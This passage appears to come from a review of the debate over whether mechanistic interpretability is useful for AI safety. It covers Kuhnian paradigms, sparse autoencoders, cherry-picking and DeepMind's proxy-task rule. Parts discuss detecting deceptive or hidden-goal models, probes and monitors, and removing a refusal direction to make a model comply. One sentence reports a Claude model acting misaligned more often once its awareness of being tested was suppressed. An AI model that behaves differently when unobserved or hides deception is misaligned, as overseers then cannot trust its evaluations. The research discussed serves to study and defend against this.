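The defence starts from the work of the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, he described how scientists can get on with solving puzzles once they share a paradigm, meaning a set of theories, methods and standards for what counts as a contribution. Before that, in the "preparadigmatic" stage, they disagree about the basics and struggle to be productive. Olah and colleagues found this stage eerily similar to interpretability in 2020, and quoted the machine learning researcher Ian Goodfellow, who doubted that the field even had the right definitions. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, likewise saw no clear consensus on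 the field's goals or on what counts as evidence.

Olah's group studied small circuits because it is very hard to say anything reliably true about a whole network. A claim about a few connected neurons is narrower, but researchers can check it rigorously. Olah (2023) explained in *Interpretability Dreams* that the group didn't start from the most important questions and work down because people who search a network for evidence of a plausible idea tend to find it, even when the idea is wrong. Suppose one layer of an image classifier detects snouts, fur and eyes separately, and only the next layer combines them into a dog's head. A probe trained to detect dog heads will succeed on the earlier layer too, so a researcher may wrongly conclude that this layer already has a dog-head detector. Olah hoped that well-understood circuits would provide a foundation for checking larger claims. He also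 thought that interpretability researchers would learn more by following their own taste, including their sense of beauty, than by reasoning backwards from safety goals.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo defended interpretability as basic science in August 2023, replying to Segerie's argument that other methods would serve almost every proposed use of interpretability better. Ngo asked readers to imagine describing the applications of electricity before anyone knew what it was, or Galileo trying to justify astronomy by its practical uses. He considered interpretability the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning, and thought this was enough reason to pursue it. But he agreed with Segerie that too many junior researchers were probably working on it.

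Segerie later accepted part of this defence. In his review of *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, he wrote that understanding how models work had value that he had been dismissing. He still couldn't name a mechanistic technique that did better than ordinary methods on a realistic task, unless the goal was interpretability itself.

### Potts's and Vaintrob's answers to skeptics

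Some skeptics say that AI is engineering and needs results more than theories. Potts compared them to structural engineers who say they don't need models of wind. To those who think networks are too complex to understand, he replied that people designed and built them, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists haven't given up on understanding those. But engineers design the training procedure, not the solution the network learns, and this weakens the second reply.

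Potts also admitted that he could not point to a success story in safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering its users excessively, people noticed from its behavior, found the causes through informal analysis, and fixed the problem with better training and instructions. As far as the public knows, none of this required analyzing the model's circuits. If his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, Potts would rely on behavioral testing in the near term, but he would also invest in interpretability for when those tests started to fail.

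Dmitry Vaintrob, an interpretability researcher, answered skeptics who reject the whole approach. He argued that if they claim interpretability will hardly ever make AI safer, a defender only has to describe a plausible future in which it does. He answered three objections this way.

One objection is that a model could hide deception so well that no inspection would find it. Vaintrob agreed that this is possible in principle but replied that training produces only certain kinds of programs. Similarly, nobody can verify every possible program, but formal verification works on some sophisticated software that people have written.

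Another objection is that nobody will ever understand a large network neuron by neuron. Vaintrob agreed with this too, but pointed out that an engineer can check that a bridge is stable without modelling the crystals in its steel. If networks also separate into levels, deception would belong to a high level, and a monitor might only have to check a few high-level behaviors for each word a model writes.

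He took most seriously the objection that dangerous AI will arrive before the research is ready. But he thought the field was well past the stage of Galileo looking through a primitive telescope. He compared it to physics in the early twentieth century, when researchers had many new ways to probe atoms but didn't know which of the regularities they found were fundamental.

Vaintrob didn't consider any of these stories more than 50% likely, and he concluded only that some fundamental research is justified. This is a good answer to the claim that interpretability could never be useful, but it doesn't answer Casper, who claimed only that the field was not yet reliably producing competitive tools.

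### Whether the field is still at the beginning

The essay *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025) disputes the first step of this defence, arguing that mechanistic interpretability inherited its paradigm from computational neuroscience and older research on artificial neural networks. Neuroscientists were already looking for the inputs that most excite a neuron and disabling parts of the brain to see what fails. They also knew about polysemantic neurons, which interpretability researchers later rediscovered.

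According to this history, a first wave of research began around 2012 and ran into trouble with polysemantic neurons. A second wave began in 2022, relied heavily on sparse autoencoders, and is now in its own crisis. Researchers still have no satisfactory definition of a feature, and a larger autoencoder often splits one feature into several. After these problems, the disappointing test on harmful requests at Google DeepMind seems to have set off the crisis.

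If this is right, the field's youth is a weaker excuse for its lack of tools. But the essay also grants that someone who sees the field as a branch of machine learning could fairly call it preparadigmatic. Both sides agree that the field lacks important concepts, which matters more than whether it is called preparadigmatic.

*mech interp lacks good paradigms* draws a conclusion less favourable to the defence from the same lack of concepts. It describes a thought experiment in which neuroscientists apply their usual techniques to a microprocessor, which engineers understand completely. Disabling parts of the chip and watching what goes wrong does not reveal how it works. Kuhn thought that research without a paradigm gathered facts more or less at random. So the close study of tractable cases, the second step of the argument, may produce many correct observations without leading to a theory.

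### Microscopes, telescopes and forgotten sciences

Olah and colleagues point out that microscopes saw little use as a scientific tool for about fifty years, until Robert Hooke published his drawings of what he saw through one, including the first picture of a cell. Olah and Jermyn add in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* that the discovery of cells was descriptive. Many decades passed before it led to measurements such as counting white blood cells in cancer research. These cases show that a descriptive science can go a long time without practical uses and still become very important.

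Potts listed theoretical physics, number theory, information theory and neural networks as fields that people once dismissed as irrelevant. These examples don't show how often dismissed fields succeed, because all four are on his list because they succeeded. Estimating the chances of a field that people dismiss today would also require counting the failures, most of which nobody remembers. Phrenology, which tried to read character from the shape of the skull, failed even though its practitioners spent decades on close observation.

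The Galileo example has a different problem. Bau (2025) told the story in *In Defense of Curiosity*, a workshop response to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which urges researchers to test their work on practical tasks. In 1609 Galileo heard about the Dutch spyglass, built his own, and improved its magnification from three times to twenty. From a bell tower in Venice, he showed senators distant ships hours before they were visible to the naked eye, and they doubled his salary. He then pointed the telescope at the sky, for which Bau saw no practical reason, and discovered moons around Jupiter.

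A reader objected that Galileo was not idly curious, since he hoped to inform an old debate about whether the Earth moves. Bau agreed and revised the text. By Bau's own account, Galileo had already shown that his instrument worked on a practical task, where it easily beat the obvious baseline. The story supports letting researchers follow their curiosity, but it is a poor argument for exempting their instruments from practical tests.

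Early microscopists had to wait for better lenses, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that interpretability researchers can already measure everything inside a network exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly, and intervene wherever they like. They therefore can't blame slow progress on imprecise measurements. An optimist could reply that the same access should make progress fast once somebody finds the right concepts.

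### What would count against the argument

A defence of interpretability that says only that the field is early can never be proved wrong, because a field can stay early for any length of time. The defence is more informative if its proponents also say what they expect to find along the way, as some have.

Olah and colleagues conjectured that similar features and circuits form in different networks. If so, researchers can apply what they learn from one model to the next. If not, they would have to concentrate on a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year". In 2020 the evidence was anecdotal, mainly a few simple detectors, such as those for curves, that recurred in different image classifiers. The group deliberately made bold claims, following the example of Theodor Schwann, who published three claims about cells in 1839. One of them, that cells form much as crystals do,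 was badly wrong, but it was specific enough for biologists to disprove.

Olah later suggested that another sign of success would be that studying small parts lets researchers predict where a larger-scale theory will break down, as the physics of molecules explains why the ideal gas law fails when a gas condenses. His best example was induction heads. When they form, they cause a bump in the curve that tracks a language model's errors during training, and they probably also explain a bump in an earlier study of how performance improves with scale. This links a small mechanism to a large effect, but researchers had seen the bump in the earlier study before anyone explained it. Predicting a new one would be stronger evidence.

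Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that the whole project depends on the assumption that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalize. The evidence is mixed. Casper's small transformer seemed to have memorized its training examples in compressed form instead of learning his rule. The researchers at Google DeepMind think that large models have some clear structure behind their main behaviors, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb on which interpretability has made little progress. If they are right, researchers can expect to understand models partially, but probably not completely.

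### Casper's rejoinder

Casper had anticipated the argument in February 2023. He accepted exploration as long as researchers labelled it clearly, spent most of their effort elsewhere, and could always explain how it could plausibly lead to something practical. If the explanation depended on a step that nobody was working on, he suggested that somebody should start working on it.

This last condition is compatible with Ngo's view that nobody can foresee the uses of a breakthrough, because Casper asked only for a plausible route rather than a forecast. Olah had such a route. If researchers could untangle the overlapping features in a model, they might be able to list them all, and the complete list might help them establish that the model would never deliberately lie. Olah called the idea highly speculative and thought it had a significant chance of failing.

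Because Olah described the route, other people could look for its weak points. Segerie noted that sparse autoencoders reproduced only about 65% of the variation in a model's activations, so any list based on them would be incomplete. He also argued that a feature for lying might mean only that the model can recognize lies. Neither objection proves that the route would fail, but researchers can see from both what they would have to solve next. The value of such criticism is a good reason to accept Casper's condition, even for very exploratory work.

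### Scientific standards without usefulness

Basic research can be judged without requiring it to produce tools useful to engineers. A researcher who claims to have found a mechanism can use it to predict the result of a new experiment, check whether the finding holds for other data and other models, and examine randomly chosen neurons or prompts.

Olah and colleagues already accepted part of this when they said that claims about circuits should be falsifiable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want an explanation to match the model's intermediate steps as well as its answers. For example, two programs can produce the same sorted list by different methods, so a correct explanation of one would be false for the other.

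Such standards would have caught many of the failures in published explanations. For example, one BERT neuron seemed to respond to song titles, but that explanation failed when researchers tested it on other collections of text. The standards would also keep useful exploration from being compared with finished tools too early.

Rigorous experiments and replication can't show whether a finding is important. A team could publish many true and replicated facts about GPT-2 small that help nobody understand any other model. Scientists usually judge importance by whether a finding explains other findings, which is one reason it matters whether circuits recur across models. Someone who funds the research to make AI safer also has to consider whether the money would do more good elsewhere, and experimental rigor can't settle that question.

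### The dispute over practical tasks

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, proposed a stricter rule. It said researchers should test their work on a "proxy task", an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards a larger goal. They could still explore freely for a limited period, ideally about two weeks, but should usually move on if they then couldn't find a task that confirmed their insights.

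The team drew this lesson from its own work on sparse autoencoders. In 2024 it had mostly measured how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed a model's activations. After six months, it had learned little about whether they would give an understandable picture of a model. It learned far more from trying them on tasks.

Ngo objected that this way of choosing projects steers people away from important discoveries. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin predicting how their theories would change the world before inventing them, and considering only plans that would produce results within ten years. Rohin Shah replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from more incremental work. Both could be right, since a few rare breakthroughs might matter more than everything else even if any particular researcher who aimed for one would probably fail.

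Critics also worry about which projects would survive. If only the score counts, researchers who do the extra work of looking inside a model must compete with people who skip it, and the winning method may teach nobody anything. Critics point to the Trojan Detection Challenge, which entrants won with statistics of the weights. *Balancing rigor and utility*, a review that broadly supports the new approach, warns that the harder people optimize for a proxy task, the further it may drift from the real goal. DeepMind's researchers themselves gave the same warning. For example, a lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a test and miss any serious deception.

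DeepMind's main answer is that a task can also test understanding. Finding a model's hidden goal is one example, and DeepMind would also accept testing any falsifiable prediction that follows from a hypothesis. For instance, if a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests, as researchers claimed, then removing that direction should make the model comply, which anyone with access to the model can check. Defining tasks this broadly brings DeepMind's rule close to the scientific standards that defenders of basic research already accept. The remaining difference is that DeepMind wants the test to come soon and the question to matter for safety.

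The team also conceded that undirected research might produce the biggest breakthroughs and that some of the field should pursue it, though its own members disagreed about how much of it to do. It argued only that curiosity already attracts more people to basic science than the value of that work justifies. This claim is an impression, and the team acknowledged that it was hard to tell whether too many people were working on ambitious reverse-engineering.

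In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) defends the goal of fully understanding networks. He writes that researchers are finding circuits that are simpler and more rigorously faithful to the model, and that such understanding makes it much easier to work out what is going on. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) argues that each side is right about something important but also misses something, and credits the pragmatists with seeing that research needs to be grounded in actual behavior and data.

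DeepMind's leading example of practical success was Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which suppressing the model's awareness of being tested raised its rate of misaligned behavior from zero to about 8%. But Jack Lindsey, whose team did this work, prefers to follow his curiosity until he understands what a model is doing, and uses a task mainly as a final check.

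## What advocates conceded and what they contested

Statements by interpretability researchers are evidence of what they believed at the time. They are useful because these researchers know the work well and have no obvious reason to belittle it. But a researcher who concedes a criticism may be mistaken, or may have changed her mind for reasons unrelated to the critics. The statements also come mainly from a few people who like to debate on internet forums. Olah and Nanda discussed Casper's post on mechanistic research with him before he published it, and Nanda corrected a mistake about induction heads, but this doesn't show whether either of them accepted the rest of the post.

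### Cherry-picking

Ryan Greenblatt, who had worked on causal scrubbing, made the bluntest statement, but he was already a skeptic, so it was not an advocate's concession. In an August 2023 comment on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, he called what people explain "extremely cherry picked". He added that even in these selected cases, replacing the real mechanism with the researchers' explanation usually makes a model perform worse than a much smaller one. He wanted researchers to explain randomly chosen parts of a model, and would have counted success as real progress even if it took enormous labor. Rohin Shah wrote under the same post that he mostly agreed with Greenblatt, but he did not mention how researchers choose their examples. The subject did not come up when Segerie debated Lucius Bushnaq that September.

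Nanda came closest to conceding the charge in the December 2023 dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*. The other participants were Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, both of Redwood Research, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum that published it. Nanda mentioned a neuron that responds to French text as a sign that models contain understandable structure. Shlegeris replied that the neuron might do something inexplicable that happens only in French text. Greenblatt added that models probably have many such neurons, which can't all do the same job.

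Nanda agreed with Greenblatt. He said his team had not tried very hard to show that the neuron responds only to French, and had studied it on one narrow collection of text. He had meant only that a random network would not contain such a neuron. He conceded the point for this example but did not say that the field's examples were unrepresentative in general.

Advocates mostly defended their methods rather than their choice of cases. For instance, the reader who told Casper that synthesized pictures complement real photographs did not claim that the published pictures were typical. Nanda, however, described one study with a better check. His students had explained an attention head in GPT-2 small that stops the model from repeating earlier words. As he remembered it, they then looked at random samples from the 5% of cases where the head helped most, and mostly found variants of the same behavior.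 This is better than choosing a few examples, but it covers only favorable cases, not everything the head does.

### Toy tasks

Advocates conceded more on this point. In *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, Bushnaq, then at Apollo Research, said he could think of only one reverse-engineering result that was probably right, Nanda's study of a small network that does modular addition, as on a clock face. He also agreed that, even in tiny networks, researchers had recognized only algorithms they already knew. This resembles Casper's complaint that toy tasks let a person supply the hypothesis in advance.

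Shah had written a month earlier that he was somewhat less excited about tracing by hand how a model performs an algorithmic task. He thought researchers kept applying the same well-tested techniques and so were not extending what interpretability could do, whereas Casper thought such tasks were too unlike the failures that matter. Shah still saw some value in the projects, which had shown, for example, that a model often contains several algorithms of different strengths for the same job.

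By December Nanda was looking for realistic tasks to give his students, such as explaining why a model refuses a request, why a jailbreak works, or why a model makes things up. Shlegeris said these were much harder than anything researchers had explained so far, and that by his definition interpretability had never succeeded on a model trained on a real task. Greenblatt proposed testing an explanation of refusal by using it to write a request that looks completely innocent but that the model strongly refuses.

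Researchers working with Nanda later found a single direction that largely controls whether a chat model refuses. They did not need a full account of how the model decides to refuse, so their success is better evidence for working on realistic tasks than for reverse engineering. In 2025 Nanda still wrote that most of the field's best results were on toy models or "yesterday's LLMs".

### Benchmarks

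Few advocates defended the lack of shared tests, but they disagreed about what such tests should measure. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Lindsey, Cunningham and Conerly described ways to evaluate how interpretable the company's sparse autoencoder features were. Such evaluations address the complaint that researchers judged features by eye, but not Casper's demand for a test of what someone can do with the features.

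Shah wanted more practical tasks, such as fixing a fault in a model, because a task "keeps you honest" by making you fail if you don't understand what is going on. He had some sympathy for colleagues who thought such tasks would distract from basic obstacles like superposition. In the December dialogue, Shlegeris asked for either a measure of progress or a clear argument that the research would eventually be useful, and worried about projects that had neither. Nanda thought it might be enough for a direction to seem promising and for experiments to provide some feedback.

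About two years after the dialogue, Nanda sounded more like Shlegeris. He wrote in reply to a reader that you can tell which research ideas work by whether they let you do anything new. The reader feared that this would draw people towards whatever was easiest to measure, and wanted them to aim at knowing true things about models instead.

Nanda also wrote in 2025 that good benchmarks are hard to make because nobody knows what is really happening inside a large model, so every measure of progress is a proxy. This grants the critics' point but makes the field look less negligent. Researchers can create known answers on a smaller scale, though, as the benchmarks with planted trojans and compiled transformers show.

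Orgad and colleagues came closest to adopting Casper's standard, arguing in 2026 that researchers should judge explanations partly by what they enable people to do. The online essay *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that usefulness doesn't remain only part of the judgment for long, because only projects with good scores survive. The essay urges researchers to commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the score.

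### Human labor and short descriptions

Casper had concluded that interpretability could scale only if researchers automated the search for hypotheses. One commenter found this too strict and suggested that human labor might stay constant or grow with the logarithm of a network's size. With logarithmic growth, a network with a billion weights would take only one and a half times as much labor as one with a million. Full automation therefore isn't logically necessary, but the commenter did not name a method that came close to such a rate.

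Bushnaq made the more ambitious argument that large networks must contain something simpler than their weights. GPT-3, an early large language model, has 175 billion weights. A polynomial with that many adjustable numbers, fitted to text from the internet, would reproduce that text but fail badly on anything new. GPT-3 handles new text, so whatever it learned must have a much shorter description than a list of its weights.

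Bushnaq supported this with singular learning theory, a branch of statistics about models in which many parameter settings produce the same behavior. Such a model can be effectively much simpler than its parameter count suggests. He thought circuits looked messy because researchers had divided networks into the wrong units. He compared interpreting single neurons to asking which transistor in a laptop's processor belongs to the web browser.

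Segerie called this one of the best arguments he had heard for the feasibility of interpretability, but replied that people might still not be able to understand a short description. A reader added that even if a trillion weights had an effective size of only a hundred million, this would be far too much for a person to comprehend. Greenblatt had similarly estimated in August that if human concepts made an explanation a thousand times shorter than a model with a trillion weights, it would still run to about 100 million words, or 200,000 pages.

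Bushnaq wouldn't say how to find the right units, because he feared the knowledge would also help people build more powerful AI. Segerie doubted that good unpublished research existed. Bushnaq's argument gives a reason to expect some simpler structure, but no evidence that anyone could extract that structure from a large model.

Bushnaq did not think that sparse autoencoders would find it either. Commenting on the December dialogue, he imagined a network that draws animals. Its first half turns a request into fifty quantities, such as furriness and tail length, and its second half draws an animal from them. A sparse autoencoder trained on the second half might find features for "giraffe" and "elephant", although that half uses only the fifty quantities. The features would describe patterns in the data rather than the steps of the network's computation.

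Another commenter, nostalgebraist, answered that a language model does a huge number of tasks but only about one at a time. An autoencoder with limited room might therefore keep the fifty quantities instead of using a thousand features for animals. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, reported a partial test in which his group trained autoencoders on a small language model and on a copy with random weights. The features from the random copy looked bad, and most had no obvious pattern. This suggests that the better features from the trained model reflect something it learned, but not that the model computes with them.

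### How much an explanation must explain

The participants in the December dialogue also disagreed about when researchers have explained enough of a model. A common measure starts from the model's loss, which is lower the better it predicts text. Researchers remove a component by fixing its output at its average, then replace it with a program that does what their explanation claims:

share explained = (loss with the component removed − loss with the program in its place) ÷ (loss with the component removed − loss of the intact model)

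In an invented example, the loss is 3.0 for the intact model, 3.5 with the component removed and 3.4 with the program in its place. The explanation accounts for 0.1 of the 0.5 increase in loss, or 20%.

Shlegeris put the figure for induction heads at perhaps 10–20% if the program only finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts the word that followed it. Greenblatt thought this matched the causal scrubbing results. Shlegeris therefore denied that induction heads exist, if the term means heads that this description explains well. Nanda replied that he had never claimed this was all they did. He thought they also performed many looser versions of the task, and that finding them at all ruled out the possibility that models were simply incomprehensible.

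Nanda's best example was the attention head that stops GPT-2 small from repeating words. The explanation of this head accounted for 77% of its effect. A more specific version accounted for 30–40%, which Shlegeris did not consider a complete explanation.

Greenblatt wanted an explanation of an entire large model to capture about 99% of its performance, because most of a language model's score comes from easy things like grammar. He roughly calculated that an explanation capturing less than 98% of GPT-4's improvement over a baseline that uses little more than word frequencies would predict text no better than the older GPT-3.5, so it might leave out everything that made GPT-4 more capable and perhaps more dangerous.

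Nanda called this "a compelling point" but was not convinced that the field needed 99%. He said he would be notably less optimistic if he became convinced. He expected GPT-4's advantage to come from a few places where it is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong, which researchers could study directly. He also thought that some of the missing performance might come from the crude way experimenters disturb a model. Shlegeris asked why Nanda didn't attribute it to errors in the explanation.

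Advocates who commented afterwards disagreed about whether 99% was attainable. Shah thought current methods could reach it only by including so much of the model that the explanation was no longer simple, and guessed that this was because models are messy. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thought the methods were just primitive.

Advocates were less attached to the standard of explaining nearly all of a model's performance. Shah doubted that interpretability had to explain 99% of performance to be useful. Marks believed most mechanistic researchers weren't relying on meeting the standard, though he admitted they sometimes said otherwise. Arthur Conmy, who had helped develop ACDC, argued that performance on all text doesn't matter if researchers judge an explanation on a narrow task. Greenblatt agreed that explaining 80% of GPT-4's success on programming problems would be impressive,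 since GPT-3.5 did much worse on them, but he expected this to be harder than explaining 80% of GPT-4's performance on ordinary text.

The advocates avoided the 99% standard largely by giving up the goal that required it. Nanda and Shah were already fairly pessimistic about listing every feature in a model to rule out deception. A narrower goal, such as fixing one fault, doesn't require a complete explanation, but interpretability then has to compete with simpler ways of fixing the fault.

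### Competitive tools

Nanda said in the dialogue that he basically agreed that mechanistic interpretability was "not currently useful" for anything outside interpretability itself. Bushnaq had said much the same in September. In August, Shah had said he wanted to try interpretability on practical tasks, but not necessarily because he expected it to beat other methods yet. These are strong concessions because all three had reason to present the field favorably. Nanda's concession covers only mechanistic work, which the participants had defined as building understanding up from low-level components.

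The critics did not conclude that the research should stop. Greenblatt supported what he called industrial policy, in which funders and researchers could back mechanistic work before it was competitive, as a government might back a new industry. He asked only that researchers seriously try other methods and compare the results.

In the dialogue, Habryka suggested asking a model an innocent question that touched on escaping human control and checking whether features related to murder and deception became active. Greenblatt replied that a probe trained to detect those topics would work without any decomposition into features. Shlegeris thought that just asking the model questions was also fairly likely to work. Nanda agreed that a probe was the obvious thing to try first. He would have trusted a sparse-autoencoder feature somewhat more but expected it to be harder to find. His team compared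 the two on harmful requests in 2025, and the probe performed better.

Marks did contest the charge, but only by forecasting a future use for interpretability. He considered cases where no labelled examples can separate what a model believes is true from what it thinks people believe. He hoped researchers could still tell the two apart by tracing what each depends on, since the model's view of what people believe should depend on features related to social reasoning. He cited a study of an image classifier that relied on misleading cues. Researchers had roughly identified which attention heads handled those cues and removed them, and the classifier generalized better without better labels.

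Greenblatt suspected that this task was so easy that a model could still do it after losing many useful parts. He also asked why researchers couldn't train several different probes and trace what they depended on. Marks said he had not considered this and would find it very exciting if it worked. If it did, the advantage would come from tracing connections, and the sparse autoencoder would be unnecessary.

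### Google DeepMind changes course

In January 2025 Casper and several of these advocates published *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The group included Sharkey, Nanda, Bushnaq, Conmy, Joshua Batson and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, and Stefan Heimersheim, who had helped solve Casper's two challenges. They wrote that the field had to solve many problems before people could realize many of its scientific and practical benefits. By signing, the advocates accepted that their tools were unfinished, and Casper accepted that the problems were worth working on. Because so many people signed the paper, it is a poor guide to what any one of them thinks about a particular charge.

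Nanda's own position changed more clearly in 2025. He had once believed that interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, because a deceptive AI could easily fake what it says but not what it thinks. He now rejected this view, writing that interpretability tools miss things and that failing to find deception in a model doesn't show there is none. He had similar doubts about every current method for checking an AI much smarter than people, and wanted interpretability as one layer of protection among several. For the less advanced systems that would come first, he would probably start by monitoring the model's written reasoning.

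When Nanda's team at Google DeepMind turned to practical tasks, its approach came close to what Casper had recommended in 2023. But the team attributed the change to its own disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, so the change doesn't show that the critics persuaded anyone. Nanda had also had doubts about complete understanding since at least the 2023 dialogue, and his view of how researchers should respond to those doubts changed more than the doubts themselves.

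Other advocates kept the more ambitious goal. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in 2025 that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, and Gao defended full reverse engineering later that year. Olah had listed five hurdles the field would face after superposition in the July 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, which suggests he saw the remaining difficulties as problems to work through rather than a reason to change course.

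### The critics revise their claims

Segerie softened some of his charges in his review of his 2023 post. He now found it "a little bit too strong" to say that using interpretability to audit for deception was out of reach, and proposed saying instead that such audits were much simpler without interpretability. Sparse autoencoders had surprised him because friends had tried the idea earlier without success. But he had seen little progress in reverse engineering, and thought the circuit for sentences like the one about Mary and John was still roughly the most interesting anyone had found in a language model.

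Casper became more critical before he became more positive. On May 5, 2024, he made ten predictions about Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders. After the paper appeared later that month, he added *EIS XIII* (2024) to his sequence, writing that the paper was full of "brilliant experiments" but had fallen short of his expectations. He had begun to worry that Anthropic's approach was better explained by "safety washing", or making a company look safer than it is, than by practical safety work. Segerie quotes him as saying that research on sparse autoencoders had led to a viral claim that interpretability would soon be solved, and apparently to a policy memo that dismissed safety advocates on the grounds that it already had been. Such claims are evidence of how people received the research, but not of whether Anthropic intended to mislead them.

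In 2025 Casper wrote a more favorable post about Anthropic's auditing game, which he called a new proof of concept for useful interpretability. This praise was consistent with his complaint that engineers lacked reliable tools, since he had already told Filan in 2023 that the field had produced good proofs of concept.
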